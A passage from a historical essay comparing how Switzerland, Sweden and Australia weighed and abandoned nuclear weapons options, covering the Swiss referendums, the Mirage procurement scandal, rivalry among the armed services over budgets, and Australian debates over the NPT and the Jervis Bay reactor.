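The Social Democrats argued that democracy lost its meaning if citizens could vote on minor matters but not on nuclear weapons. They also complained that politicians too often uncritically followed the army command and its experts. Their opponents asked voters to trust parliament, and many of them treated the proposal as a ban in disguise. According to Bolliger's companion article, *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament* (2010), they again claimed that enemies of the state were at work among the naive pacifists. They thus repeated the charge of communist sympathy made against the absolute ban, even though this proposal was about procedure and came from a party that now sat in the government.

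The party campaigned without much enthusiasm, especially in German-speaking Switzerland, and did not print a poster. The peace movement, whose own initiative had failed a year earlier, did much of the campaigning.

Basel-Stadt, a German-speaking half-canton, joined the four cantons that had supported the ban. The yes share rose by three percentage points because there were almost 86,000 fewer no votes than in 1962. Yes votes also fell, by almost 13,000, even though the Social Democrats had switched from an official no to an official yes. This suggests that either their supporters had already made up their minds or many of them did not vote because the campaign was half-hearted.

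### What the votes changed

Neither vote authorized a bomb. Parliament already had the power to acquire nuclear weapons and kept it, but a program would still have needed money from the budget.

The Swiss Federal Council nevertheless read the first result as support for its policy. In its June 1962 report, it wrote that voters and cantons, like parliament, had accepted that the way to nuclear weapons must stay open in principle. This was true only in that they had refused to ban the weapons in the constitution. Switzerland never held a vote on whether its army should have them, and people could reject a permanent ban on all nuclear weapons and still not want the country to buy any. The Social Democratic leadership had recommended a no in 1962 because it wanted voters to decide later.

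The votes may have encouraged the military planners. Their report on domestic manufacture, cost estimates and first request for bombs all came within a year of the second vote. Stussi-Lauterburg writes that the planners began serious work in 1963 and 1964, but connects this with the fear of war after the Cuban crisis. The ambition also predated both votes. In March 1960 the chief of the General Staff, Jakob Annasohn, had asked to seek offers for nuclear weapons from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and to propose cooperation on testing to France and Sweden.

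The Federal Council turned Annasohn down. In June 1964, after winning both votes, it cut the planning to one specialist and again told the military to ask permission before making contacts abroad. Ministers did not become bolder after 1963, which suggests that fear of the voters had not been the main thing holding them back.

The campaigns may still have made it politically harder to pursue a bomb. In its public response to the first initiative, the government said that it would consider acquiring nuclear weapons only on terms that left Swiss sovereignty and neutrality intact, and that no such offer existed. It also learned that majorities in four cantons wanted a ban. According to Borel, some supporters of the compromise worried that leaving the law unchanged would deepen misunderstandings between German-speaking Switzerland and the French- and Italian-speaking regions. A government that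 seeks consensus would have found it politically difficult to go ahead against most voters in Geneva and Lausanne.

But popular opposition would have caused the government the most difficulty when it asked parliament to pay for weapons, and the program never got that far. Stussi-Lauterburg links the 1964 cutback to the Mirage affair and does not mention the campaigns as a cause. Opposition was probably one more reason for caution, but it does not explain well why the work shrank when it did.

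Campaigners in Switzerland and Sweden used many of the same moral and military arguments in the same years. In Sweden, where the foreign minister worked for disarmament, polls turned heavily against the bomb. The Swiss government publicly defended the nuclear option, and about two-thirds of voters refused to rule it out. A poll and a referendum measure different things, but the contrast fits Cole's argument that Swedish leaders helped create the opinion they later had to respect.

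### The initiative on the UN ban treaty

Swiss campaigners are again trying to put a nuclear ban into the constitution. Switzerland took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and voted to adopt it in 2017, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. The treaty came into force in 2021 and bans its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The Federal Council decided in 2018, 2019 and 2024 not to join.

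It did so against some of the advice it received. A later Swiss government report states that an interdepartmental working group found that humanitarian, legal and peace-policy considerations tended to favor joining. Both chambers of parliament called for membership in 2018, according to Eblenkamp (2026) of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which supports the new initiative.

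After the refusal in 2024, an alliance of more than 20 organizations began collecting signatures for an initiative. Swissinfo's *Initiative for Switzerland to back nuclear weapon ban launched* reported that the alliance had until 2 January 2026 to collect 100,000. It submitted the initiative in December 2025 with 105,674 valid signatures. The initiative would commit Switzerland to joining the treaty and require the Federal Council to ratify it, according to *Medienmappe Einreichung Atomwaffenverbot* (2025), a press folder from the Group for a Switzerland without an Army (GSoA).

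On 1 April 2026, 64 years to the day after the first nuclear vote, the government recommended rejecting the initiative without a counterproposal. It instructed the foreign ministry to send parliament a formal dispatch by autumn, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026). Parliament must consider the proposal before it goes to the voters and cantons.

The campaigners appeal to neutrality and the Swiss humanitarian tradition, as their predecessors did in 1962. The government's case has changed more, since it no longer defends a Swiss nuclear option, which the country gave up under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It now argues that joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would be symbolic, because no nuclear-armed state has joined, and would complicate cooperation with Switzerland's security partners. It still objects to constitutional limits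 on its freedom to decide.

A Demoscope survey found clear public support for joining the ban, according to Bluewin's *Swiss population clearly says yes to nuclear weapons ban*. However, ICAN commissioned the survey. Even with a solid national majority, the proposal would fail if most cantons voted no.

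## Armed services, treasuries and the cost of a bomb

The best evidence that the bomb lost out to other military spending comes from Switzerland and Sweden. The Swiss government cut its bomb planning to a single specialist in June 1964, a year after it won the second of the two nuclear votes. Voters had shown no sign of changing their minds, but the price of the country's new fighter aircraft had risen by more than half a billion francs. In Sweden, the military command campaigned for the bomb in the 1950s but had stopped pressing for it by 1965, when the air force was worried about paying for its own new fighter.

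This explanation can be true even if both countries could have afforded a bomb. A weapons program costs money for many years before it produces anything, and in peacetime most of that money comes out of a defense budget that others are counting on. Some officers are therefore among those with the most to lose, although they would otherwise be likely to support the bomb.

### Sweden's services and their aircraft

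When Nils Swedlund called for nuclear weapons in 1954, the military command largely agreed with him. According to Jonter, that agreement began to weaken in the early 1960s, partly because the services competed for funds. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, and they feared losing out in later budgets. (Jonter writes "the armed forces and the navy", but he must mean the army.) Their fear was reasonable, since FOA's planners wanted Saab attack aircraft to carry the weapons.

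The air force had the most to gain from a bomb, but it also had doubts. It was developing an expensive new fighter, presumably the one that became the Viggen, and a nuclear program might have forced the government to cancel the aircraft or buy fewer of them. That could have left the air force with too few modern aircraft to deliver the bomb.

Changes in American doctrine weakened the case for a Swedish bomb. In the 1950s the United States had relied on "massive retaliation", the threat to answer an attack with large-scale nuclear strikes at the start of a war. The Kennedy administration moved away from this policy after taking office in 1961. Swedish planners then came to expect that armies would use nuclear weapons on a smaller scale, as particular situations required. If so, conventional forces would have to do more of the fighting, and there was less reason to sacrifice them for a bomb.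 The planners still wanted to keep the option of building one, and they continued to discuss tactical weapons.

In a 1965 report, the commander-in-chief called the nuclear decision a political matter and asked only for money to continue research. He thus avoided ranking the bomb against aircraft, ships and tanks. He also left the decision to a government whose prime minister had privately turned against the bomb by 1961.

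Cole argues more broadly that Sweden could not afford nuclear weapons as well as generous social programs and a strong conventional military. The Social Democrats were committed to the welfare state, so they had to choose between the other two. FOA had known since the mid-1950s roughly what a bomb would cost, but Jonter's account of the rivalry does not include how much each service expected to lose. It is therefore hard to tell how much the officers were reacting to actual cuts rather than imagined ones.

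Competition between the services cannot explain why the government put off the decision in the 1950s. Tage Erlander began to doubt the bomb in 1957, while the military command was still firmly in favor. As late as August 1963, the command's representative objected to the test ban because it would limit Sweden's freedom of action. Competition does help to explain why so few people fought for the bomb later. The Conservatives had based their case on the commander-in-chief's arguments, and by 1965 he was no longer making them. But his retreat may have had other causes, including the officers' growing belief that the United States would protect Sweden.

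### What a Swiss bomb would have cost

According to Stussi-Lauterburg, Swiss planners estimated in November 1963 that the uranium program would cost about a third as much as the plutonium program and would begin with 20 million francs for pure research. In 1968 the General Staff's operations section produced a more ambitious plan for 400 uranium warheads within 15 years, to arm existing fighters, missile launchers and a guided missile that Switzerland had yet to buy.

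In a draft budget from 1964, the Military Department expected to spend 8.3 billion francs on defense from 1965 to 1969, or about 1.66 billion a year. The table compares the yearly figure with the average annual cost of each plan.

| Plan | Total cost (francs) | Period | Average per year | Share of planned defense spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium, 1963 | 720 million | 35 years | 21 million | 1.2% |
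| Plutonium, 1963 | 2,100 million | 27 years | 78 million | 4.7% |
| 400 uranium warheads, 1968 | 1,500–2,625 million | 15 years | 100–175 million | 6–11% |

Annual costs would have varied widely around these averages, because research is cheap and factories are expensive. Even so, Switzerland could have paid for the uranium program of 1963. A study by government scientists that year concluded that a tactical arsenal was financially feasible, according to Benno Zogg's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama.

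The plans look more expensive when compared with only the uncommitted part of the budget. Running costs, earlier commitments and new buildings would use up most of the 8.3 billion francs, leaving about 1.63 billion for new equipment over the five years. At their average rates of spending, the uranium program would have taken about 6 percent of that sum and the plutonium program 24 percent. The 1968 plan would have taken roughly a third to a half of a similar equipment budget, which would have meant giving up a lot of artillery and many aircraft.

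### The Mirage affair

In April 1961 the Federal Council asked parliament for 871 million francs for the air force, of which 827.9 million was for 100 Mirage III S fighters. Swiss firms were to build most of these French aircraft under license. The price was enormous for the time, but the proposal met hardly any resistance in parliament, according to the Swiss Federal Archives. The military also saw the Mirage as a possible nuclear bomber. Etienne Primault, the air force commander, had said in 1957 that such an aircraft could carry atom bombs to Moscow, and in May 1964 planners requested 50 bombs and named the Mirage as the carrier.

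The government had told parliament that the French design needed only a few minor changes. Procurement officials then chose an American electronics system, strengthened the airframe, added a starter turbine to the engine and adapted the aircraft to the mountain caverns where the air force kept its planes. Costs began to rise almost at once. In July 1961, the day before Switzerland signed the contracts, the Military Department's technical branch expected to overspend by 85 million francs. Paul Chaudet, the minister in charge of the department, had heard a lower figure of 43 to 48 million. He had the contracts signed without informing the rest of the government.

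By February 1964 the department needed another 576 million. Modoux (2014), in *Du Mirage au Gripen*, describes how an uncomfortable Chaudet told his irritated colleagues on 28 February. The minutes call it an "embarrassing matter", according to the catalogue of Dodis, the research center that publishes Swiss diplomatic documents.

The government sent parliament its request for 576 million francs on 24 April. Stussi-Lauterburg's history gives this figure in one place but incorrectly gives 567 million in another. The parliamentary inquiry's report, Bundesblatt's *Bericht der vom Nationalrat und vom Ständerat eingesetzten Kommissionen* (1964), divides the 576 million into 356 million for the aircraft themselves and 220 million for inflation.

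The lower house suspended its debate on 10 June and voted for an investigation, and the upper house followed a week later. Thirty-two members of the two houses worked together over the summer and questioned 51 people. Stussi-Lauterburg calls this the first parliamentary investigation in the history of the modern federal state. The investigation was improvised, because parliament created its formal commission of inquiry only afterwards and first used it in 1989, according to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Tücken einer Flugzeugbeschaffung*.

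The investigators reported on 1 September that 100 Mirages would cost between 1,500 and 1,700 million francs, about twice the price parliament had approved. They were certain that parliament would have refused the purchase in 1961 had it known the full cost. They also argued that the overrun would use up 476 million of the 750 million francs set aside for aircraft and air defense until 1969, and that any further money would have to come from the other arms. They pointed out that the army could equip two heavy anti-aircraft regiments for 100 million francs. The Swedish army and navy had made the same argument against the Swedish air force.

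Parliament cut the order to 57 aircraft. The government suspended Primault, and the chief of the General Staff, Jakob Annasohn, left soon afterwards. Chaudet stayed in office until November 1966, when he resigned under pressure from his own party.

### How the affair reached the bomb

On 24 April 1964, Annasohn asked Chaudet for 20 million francs for nuclear weapons research. The timing was very bad, because the government asked parliament for the extra Mirage money the same day. Annasohn wanted to spend the 20 million over three years on finding uranium in Switzerland, working on enrichment centrifuges, and studying weapons technology and possible tests. On 5 June the Federal Council took note of the planners' report on domestic manufacture and asked two departments to spend about three years preparing the basis for a decision, but it would pay for only one expert on the General Staff.

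The ministers made this decision five days before the lower house voted for an investigation, so they were not carrying out the investigation's recommendations. But they already faced an outcry in parliament and the press. According to Stussi-Lauterburg, the 20 million francs implied a commitment to the full 720 million, and the government had just seen the Mirage exceed its estimate. If the uranium program had overrun as badly, it would have cost between 1.3 and 1.5 billion.

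The government could not easily hide the spending either. In December 1958 it had accepted the finance department's condition that money for nuclear weapons appear separately in the budget. Any serious program would therefore have to go before a parliament that had just learned that the Military Department had misled it.

The affair also made a Swiss bomb less likely for reasons largely unrelated to its price. Annasohn and Primault had been among the bomb's most senior supporters. Zogg adds that the affair set back officials' hopes that the Mirage purchase would lead to cooperation with France on nuclear weapons. The investigators also questioned the doctrine of mobile warfare, under which Swiss forces would counterattack an invader, possibly on enemy territory. The officers who favored this doctrine were the ones most interested in nuclear weapons. The defense concept of 1966 gave tanks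 and aircraft a smaller role and mentioned nuclear arms only in passing.

### Celio and the finance department

The planners persisted when Nello Celio took over the Military Department in 1967, proposing a working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time members over five years. Celio was skeptical and allowed only two or three people to work on the subject. In May 1968, after the operations section had produced its plan for 400 warheads, he also rejected a secret committee to coordinate the work. The chief of the General Staff then had the matter reconsidered and won approval.

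Celio took over as finance minister on 1 July 1968, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Stussi-Lauterburg writes that from then on the finance department clearly signalled its opposition to a Swiss bomb. In 1969 its officials refused to include 1.5 million francs for uranium centrifuges in the 1970 budget. The government signed the treaty that November.

Lack of money cannot fully explain that refusal, because 1.5 million francs was less than a thousandth of a year's planned defense spending. Finance officials may have seen it as the first installment of something much larger, as ministers probably had in 1964. Celio, the finance minister, also had little political reason to pay for centrifuges. As defense minister he had thought it wrong to sign the treaty without getting something in return, but by August 1968, according to Zogg, he was publicly hoping that Switzerland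 would have the courage to join.

Even after Switzerland ratified the treaty in 1977, the last working committee's studies on how to remain a threshold state had to compete for funds with other projects, such as protecting equipment against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. A reform after the Mirage affair had introduced a chief of armament to oversee weapons purchases. In the committee's last decade, the chief and his staff steered its discussions away from how to trigger a bomb.

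### Was cost the reason or the excuse?

Swiss ministers had held back from acquiring nuclear weapons long before the Mirage affair. The Federal Council declared publicly in July 1958 that the army needed them. But that October a senior government lawyer, Rudolf Bindschedler, privately told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire them only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain lost their monopoly. In March 1960, a month after France tested its first bomb, the government refused to let Annasohn seek offers from foreign suppliers, though it did not yet know what the weapons would cost.

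Early Swiss research had enough money. The commission that the government set up in 1946 to study atomic energy spent only a little more than half of its 18 million francs between 1947 and 1951. Its main difficulty was getting uranium.

The Mirage purchase suggests that a high price did not have to end a weapons program. The investigators estimated that even 50 aircraft would cost 1,300 to 1,400 million francs, far more than parliament had approved for 100. They still recommended buying a smaller number, because they thought the army needed some high-performance aircraft and because canceling the order would waste about 850 million. The Mirage had a clear military purpose, contracts had been signed and factories were already at work. Work on the bomb had gone no further than a 58-page report and a request for research money, so the government could drop it at almost no loss.

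The Mirage affair therefore probably explains why the Swiss work shrank in 1964, but not why it had advanced so little by then. Without the scandal, Annasohn might well have received some of his 20 million francs, and Stussi-Lauterburg thinks the project might have continued along the lines set out in 1958. But to build a bomb, the planners would still have needed ministers to make a decision they had been avoiding for years. The scandal gave reluctant ministers a real reason to say no, because it had destroyed their trust in the department's figures.

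In Sweden, cost probably mattered most because it gave officers a reason to stop pressing a government that had already lost interest. Cole's argument about the welfare state also depends on politics. Swedish leaders could have cut social spending or raised taxes if they had wanted the bomb badly enough, and Cole concludes that politics ended the program. In his conference report with Rosengren, Jonter argues instead that both countries went wrong by making the bomb part of a civil reactor program, which caused long delays. This fits the argument about money, because a slow program must be funded in more annual budgets, and rivals have more chances to take its funds.

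Britain and France paid for their bombs despite similar objections. In October 1946 the British finance minister, Hugh Dalton, and the trade minister, Stafford Cripps, argued that the country could not afford a plant to enrich uranium. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted on building it because he did not want Britain to depend on the United States. The following January, when Britain was still rationing bread, a small group of ministers that excluded Dalton and Cripps approved the bomb itself. French governments began preparing a bomb in the 1950s while fighting an expensive war in Algeria, and Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, considered the bomb essential to French independence.

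Both countries had larger economies than Sweden or Switzerland, which made the cost easier to bear. They also wanted the standing of a great power and a deterrent under their own control, which other weapons could not give them. Swedish and Swiss officers mainly wanted to stop an invasion. Fighters, artillery and anti-aircraft guns could help with that too, so the bomb had to compete with them for money.

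## Australia: ministers and officials contest the nuclear option

The Australian air force had less to fear from acquiring nuclear weapons than the Swedish air force did, because it hoped to buy finished weapons from Britain and carry them on aircraft it already owned. In September 1956 Athol Townley, the minister for air, argued for buying them because the Canberra bomber carried so few conventional bombs that the air force would need many flights to do much damage.

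The argument that followed was almost entirely among ministers, officers and officials, and most of it was secret. Voters could not force a referendum, and unlike the Swedish Social Democrats, no governing party came close to splitting over the bomb. Australia is therefore the best evidence for the view that leaders and departments decided the matter.

### An air marshal's approaches to Britain

Air Marshal Frederick Scherger, the head of the air force, was the keenest advocate of nuclear weapons. In March 1957 Robert Menzies, the prime minister, and two of his ministers asked Scherger's British counterpart, Sir Dermot Boyle, whether Britain could supply them. Boyle saw "hardly a hope", because Britain had few to spare, but suggested that Australia make a formal request. Menzies's department then delayed the proposal for about eight months.

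Scherger went ahead in August 1957 and asked Boyle directly about buying tactical weapons, probably without Menzies's knowledge, according to Walsh. Boyle was encouraging this time, and wrote in September that the British chiefs of staff would support a sale if Australia decided to build up a nuclear bomber force.

Philip Baxter, chairman of the AAEC, the civil nuclear agency, wanted to build a plant at Mount Isa to make weapons-grade plutonium. He argued that Britain might join in to secure a supply for itself. His plan lost out to the proposal to buy.

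Menzies raised the subject mildly with Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, in January 1958, saying that he had "considerable personal doubts" about the wisdom of an Australian nuclear capability. Macmillan replied that the United States wanted no more nuclear powers, and offered information instead of warheads. The three Australian service chiefs still wanted nuclear weapons, but in February the Defence Committee asked only for more information.

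Senior officers still seem to have kept up their private contacts with London. In April 1958 Menzies had his defence minister forbid the Defence Committee and the service chiefs to start discussions with the British about obtaining nuclear weapons without the minister's specific approval. The order suggests that officers had been pursuing their own policy and that the prime minister could stop them when he chose.

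Four months later Menzies sounded different. The US Congress had just loosened its restrictions on sharing nuclear information with Britain, and Menzies asked Aubrey Jones, the visiting British minister of supply, about warheads for Australia. According to the British and Australian record of the talks, he had no ambition to acquire strategic weapons but felt that "possession of some tactical nuclear weapons would be inescapable". About two weeks later, when Macmillan wrote to offer further discussions, Menzies retreated. He replied, in a letter the defence minister had drafted, that actual possession "does not arise at this stage". Scherger then went to London on the understanding that he would only gather information, and there he suggested how Australia might pay.

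### How willing was Britain?

British ministries were more willing to help than the Australians realized. The air staff expected a country that bought bombs to buy British bombers too. The Commonwealth Relations Office worried that a refusal would lead Australia to turn to the Americans for its equipment, and the Ministry of Supply promised to do its best to overcome the difficulties.

The main obstacle to a sale was Britain's need for American consent to pass on anything based on American information. A sale was far from certain, and some British officials may have cared more about keeping Australia interested than about delivering a bomb. But Macmillan invited Australia to go further in a letter of August 1958, and Menzies declined most of what he proposed, so British reluctance alone cannot explain why Australia did not acquire a bomb.

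In 1959 the Australian cabinet rejected a proposal for tactical nuclear weapons in that year's strategic review. In November it decided not to ask for information from planned British tests, reasoning that only a few major powers should have nuclear weapons.

The bomb's advocates turned to aircraft and missiles, over which the cabinet had less control. British defense officials believed that Australia had chosen their Bloodhound anti-aircraft missile because a later version would carry a nuclear warhead, but the British Treasury canceled that version. In July 1961 Townley, by then defense minister, told the British that if Australia bought their new TSR-2 strike aircraft, it would want to be sure of getting nuclear weapons for the plane. Australia ordered the American F-111 instead.

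### What did Menzies want in 1961?

Menzies made his boldest request during negotiations for a ban on nuclear tests. Britain wanted to revive the talks by offering the Soviet Union monitoring posts in Australia. Menzies told his cabinet that Australia should ask for something in return: if important countries in the Pacific or Indian Ocean acquired nuclear weapons, Australia should have access to British know-how or, preferably, the right to draw on the British stockpile.

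The cabinet agreed on 13 June 1961. Menzies then asked Macmillan for either full manufacturing data or an arrangement to supply ready-made weapons, which he called more practical. Macmillan was sympathetic but said he would have to consult the Americans.

The Australian government was about to send the same proposal to Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere on 1 September. A test ban now looked unlikely, and without one Australia would have no monitoring posts to trade. The government stopped the letter to Rusk, and Menzies advised Macmillan to wait for a better time. Walsh found no sign of another attempt before the Chinese test of 1964.

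Walsh portrays Menzies as a reluctant leader whom defense officials kept pushing toward the bomb. Hymans (2000), in *Isotopes and Identity*, replies that Menzies dominated Australian foreign policy and knew he wanted a firmer British guarantee rather than an Australian arsenal. Menzies feared communist China but thought Australia too weak to face it alone. He therefore avoided anything that might force Britain to choose between Australia and the United States.

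Hymans supports this with the timing of the request. On 6 June 1961, a week before the cabinet decision, an intelligence report for the Australian chiefs of staff warned that China might test a bomb by the end of the year. By 1963 the forecasts were less alarming, and Australia joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty without asking for anything. This is a good objection to Walsh, because steady pressure from the services cannot explain why Menzies bargained over one test ban and not the next. But the report may have influenced the request less than Hymans suggests. Menzies's long submission to cabinet is dated 7 June, only a day later, so he had probably already settled on the request, perhaps because of earlier warnings.

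Two details fit Hymans's account badly: the "inescapable" remark of 1958, which Hymans does not discuss, and the request for manufacturing data, which would have helped Australia make its own bombs. But *Three visions of the bomb* (Leah and Lyon, 2010) quotes Menzies saying in 1957 that the world benefited from having these weapons in American, British and Soviet hands "and in no others". Menzies also dropped the matter too easily for a leader determined to have a bomb. He probably wanted to be sure of British weapons in an emergency, and was inconsistent about how much that required.

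### Gorton takes office

The Chinese test and the British plan to withdraw forces from Southeast Asia revived the question of whether Australia should seek nuclear weapons. Menzies retired in January 1966, and his successor, Harold Holt, kept the option open but did little to develop it. That year the United States asked Australia to let the International Atomic Energy Agency take over American inspections of its nuclear facilities. Some ministers would rather have closed the Lucas Heights research reactor than agree. The cabinet gave way in June, after defense officials advised that the inspections would not directly affect a weapons program. It also rejected a power reactor that Baxter wanted but the Prime Minister's Department opposed.

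Holt disappeared while swimming in December 1967, and the governing parties chose John Gorton to replace him. As a senator in 1957, Gorton had urged the government to obtain "some measure of atomic or hydrogen defense" because he did not want to rely wholly on American or British weapons. He was the only one of the four Liberal prime ministers who clearly wanted an Australian bomb. His ally Baxter, an English-born chemist who had worked on the wartime American bomb project, headed the agency that would have to produce the material for a bomb.

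By March 1968, Department of Supply officials and AAEC scientists had estimated the cost of two possible programs. A power reactor program costing A$144 million, including extra research and development, could produce enough plutonium for 30 fission weapons a year. A uranium enrichment program costing A$184 million would supply the fission explosives needed to set off at least ten thermonuclear weapons (hydrogen bombs) a year. The officials expected the plutonium program to take seven to ten years at most, and the enrichment program about as long.

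Hymans calls the cheaper program affordable. But both agencies had long favored a nuclear option, which is reason to suspect the estimates were low. The Department of External Affairs also doubted that bombs alone would help much. In a note to its minister that month, it argued that Australia could deter a nuclear attack only with intercontinental missiles and enough weapons to strike back after being hit.

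### The fight over the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forced the government to choose a policy. In February 1968, Defence Department planners advised that Australia should be prepared to sign. But a month later, a working group of officials recommended signing only with qualifications and possible amendments.

At a Defence Committee meeting on 21 March, James Plimsoll, the head of External Affairs, argued for signing the treaty. He wanted it to restrain other countries, especially Indonesia, and thought Australia needed good relations with Washington more than a bomb it could not make credible. Baxter and Lenox Hewitt, the head of Gorton's department, answered that Australia could build a credible deterrent if it wanted to. Hewitt also objected to foreign inspectors. Sir Henry Bland, who chaired the meeting and headed the Defence Department, ignored his planners' advice and sided with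 the opponents.

Rusk met Gorton the next month and reported "a full battery of reservations" in a cable reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Australia nuclear proliferation history*. Gorton did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years without knowing how Asia would develop. American officials who came to explain the treaty found that AAEC representatives were confident they could make a weapon and wanted to be able to do so at very short notice.

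By 1969, Gorton and the ministers for defence, supply and national development opposed signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wanted Australia to control every stage of producing nuclear fuel. The external affairs minister, the treasurer and some defence officials supported the treaty. By the middle of the year most of the cabinet opposed it, but they preferred to leave it unsigned rather than reject it openly.

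Supporters of the treaty found a way to appeal to people who wanted to keep a nuclear option. These people would give up less by signing if the treaty allowed more nuclear work, and in March 1968 an External Affairs official had advised that a member could take its technology "to the brink" of making a nuclear explosive without breaking the treaty. Hubbard (2004) concludes in *From Ambivalence to Influence* that the treaty's opponents lost the struggle inside the government, but that the struggle led Australia to demand and obtain American explanations of what the treaty allowed.

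### Why Gorton signed

Gorton had told the British high commissioner in August 1968 that it would be stupid to sign a treaty without intending to ratify it. In October 1969 he opened his election campaign by promising not to sign unless the treaty changed substantially. Four months later he signed it without intending to ratify it. Gough Whitlam, the Labor leader, said Gorton had announced the signing in "the most grudging and graceless manner possible".

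Several things had changed since the campaign. West Germany, Japan, Italy and Switzerland had signed, leaving Australia increasingly alone. Baxter later said that fear of "conspicuous isolation" was the main reason officials recommended signing. William McMahon, who supported the treaty, had become external affairs minister in November 1969. The treaty was also about to come into force, after which Australia could no longer sign without ratifying.

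Even the AAEC came to support signing the treaty. *Note from Shann to Booker* (Shann 1970), an internal External Affairs memorandum, records that a member of the AAEC's staff telephoned the department on 10 February 1970 to say that the full commission had met the day before and "strongly urged" Australia to sign, with reservations. Walsh, writing before the official volume of these documents appeared, treated the commission's change of position as one of several poorly supported explanations. The note makes that explanation much more credible, although Baxter personally continued to oppose the treaty for years.

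The National Archives of Australia's *Cablegram regarding declaration non use nuclear weapons* suggests that Gorton gave in to American pressure, while Hymans finds that the pressure had little effect. The changes inside the Australian government would explain a signature that committed it to so little. Reynolds and Lee (2013), in the official volume *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty 1945–1974*, describe a reluctant decision after considerable debate. The decision was a compromise between the two sides.

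### The reactor at Jervis Bay

Gorton had meanwhile found a way to pursue a bomb without asking his cabinet to approve one. In the same campaign speech of October 1969, he promised to build a nuclear power station at Jervis Bay, on the coast of New South Wales. The government presented the project as economic development and required bidders to offer either a reactor that ran on natural uranium or an enrichment plant along with the reactor. Either would free Australia from depending on foreign fuel, which suited both economic nationalists and anyone who wanted a weapons option.

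In August 1969 David Fairbairn, the minister for national development, told the cabinet that the reactor would produce six tons of plutonium over 25 years, and that the project had "important long term defense implications". That is roughly 240 kilograms a year, or about 8 kilograms each for 30 weapons, so he may well have been thinking of a reactor much like the one in the 1968 estimates.

Baxter told the press in 1969 that a nuclear industry would let a future government move toward weapons with little delay. Gorton denied any connection to weapons at the time, but admitted in 1999 that the reactor had interested him because it could supply electricity and, "if you decided later on", make an atomic bomb.

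Baxter wanted the Canadian CANDU, a heavy-water reactor and the best design on offer for making weapons plutonium. But the government's cover story was that it wanted a power station, so the evaluators compared the bids on cost and engineering. An independent report by Bechtel, an American engineering company, found that only a British and a German design deserved further study. Baxter drafted a decision that kept the CANDU on the shortlist anyway.

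Maurice Timbs, another member of the commission, objected in a confidential memo in November 1970. He wrote that the draft included the Canadian reactor, the CANDU, "merely because" it could run wholly on natural uranium, and that the tender did not have to be read so strictly. He added that the commission could not object if the government wanted a CANDU for other reasons, and he evidently understood what those were.

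Baxter had no good reply. The real argument for the CANDU was military, and only the government could make it. Gorton could not do so openly, because his cabinet had never agreed to build a bomb and he had signed the treaty nine months earlier. The AAEC's scientists found serious technical and safety problems with the Canadian design and strongly recommended the British one, and Baxter accepted their judgment.

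The British reactor could also produce plutonium in theory, but Keith Alder, a senior AAEC scientist, later told Hymans that "no one in their right mind" would try to make it that way. Gorton and Baxter had avoided a cabinet argument about weapons by presenting the reactor as a power project, but they had also left the choice of reactor to people with strong reasons to pick one poorly suited to making a bomb.

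### McMahon and Whitlam

Gorton lost office in March 1971, before the cabinet had made a final decision on the reactor. His party had turned against him for many reasons, and the bomb does not seem to have been an important one. His successor, McMahon, who had been treasurer and external affairs minister, had never liked the project. He put it off indefinitely, citing its cost and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Gorton had signed intending his signature to mean very little.

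But McMahon did not ratify the treaty, and the nuclear option remained open after Gorton left office. A 1971 Defence Department strategy paper, which the Nautilus Institute also reproduces, said Australia had no present need for nuclear weapons but recommended shortening the time it would need to acquire them. Baxter moved on to uranium enrichment. Between July 1971 and February 1972, Australian technicians visited Pierrelatte, the French plant that enriched uranium for the military, three times. McMahon probably wanted the money from selling enriched uranium, but Baxter's handwritten notes include estimates of how many bombs a similar plant could supply.

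Labor won the election of December 1972 and ratified the treaty the next month. Whitlam's government formally canceled Jervis Bay and removed Baxter and the physicist Ernest Titterton, another prominent advocate of a nuclear option, from several advisory committees. The enrichment project with France soon collapsed. William Morrison, Labor's foreign affairs spokesman, had told an American diplomat in 1971 that the push for an Australian bomb was "irresponsible" and that a Labor government would join the treaty. The new government took office with a settled policy, while its predecessors had to work one out between departments.

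### Departments or national identity?

Walsh describes a contest in which the armed services and the AAEC wanted a nuclear option, while External Affairs and the Treasury opposed it. Outside events such as the Chinese nuclear test gave each side a chance to press its case. Walsh points out that the services tried hardest to buy weapons in the 1950s, when Australia was comparatively safe, and that the country gave up the option as its surroundings became less secure. The level of danger alone therefore does not explain the policy.

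Hymans puts more weight on how leaders saw Australia. Menzies and Holt feared Asian communism and thought Australia could not cope alone, so they relied on their allies. Gorton and Baxter shared the fear but had more confidence in Australia, so they wanted a bomb. Whitlam was as nationalist as Gorton but did not regard China as a mortal enemy. His government recognized communist China and saw no use for an Australian bomb.

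The treaty fight gives Hymans some of his best evidence, because both the Defence Department and the AAEC were divided. Bland contradicted the planners in his own department. Timbs and the AAEC's scientists blocked the reactor their chairman wanted, and the full commission then asked the government to sign a treaty he opposed. The AAEC had no clear bureaucratic interest in a bomb if so many of its people were content with an ordinary power station.

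But while national identity can explain why Gorton wanted the bomb, it does not explain why his reactor project failed or why he signed a treaty he disliked. Those outcomes depended on ministers and officials who could block him. McMahon's career cannot settle the dispute, because he held traditional views about Australia's allies, as Hymans would expect, but had also run the two departments that Walsh identifies as opponents of the bomb.

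Australian policy after 1975 supports Hymans's argument more strongly. The Liberals returned to power under Malcolm Fraser, a former defence minister, a year after India had tested a nuclear device. If the departments had been waiting for a friendlier government, this was their opportunity, but Fraser kept Labor's policy. He also shared much of Labor's new attitude to China and went to Beijing on his first foreign visit.

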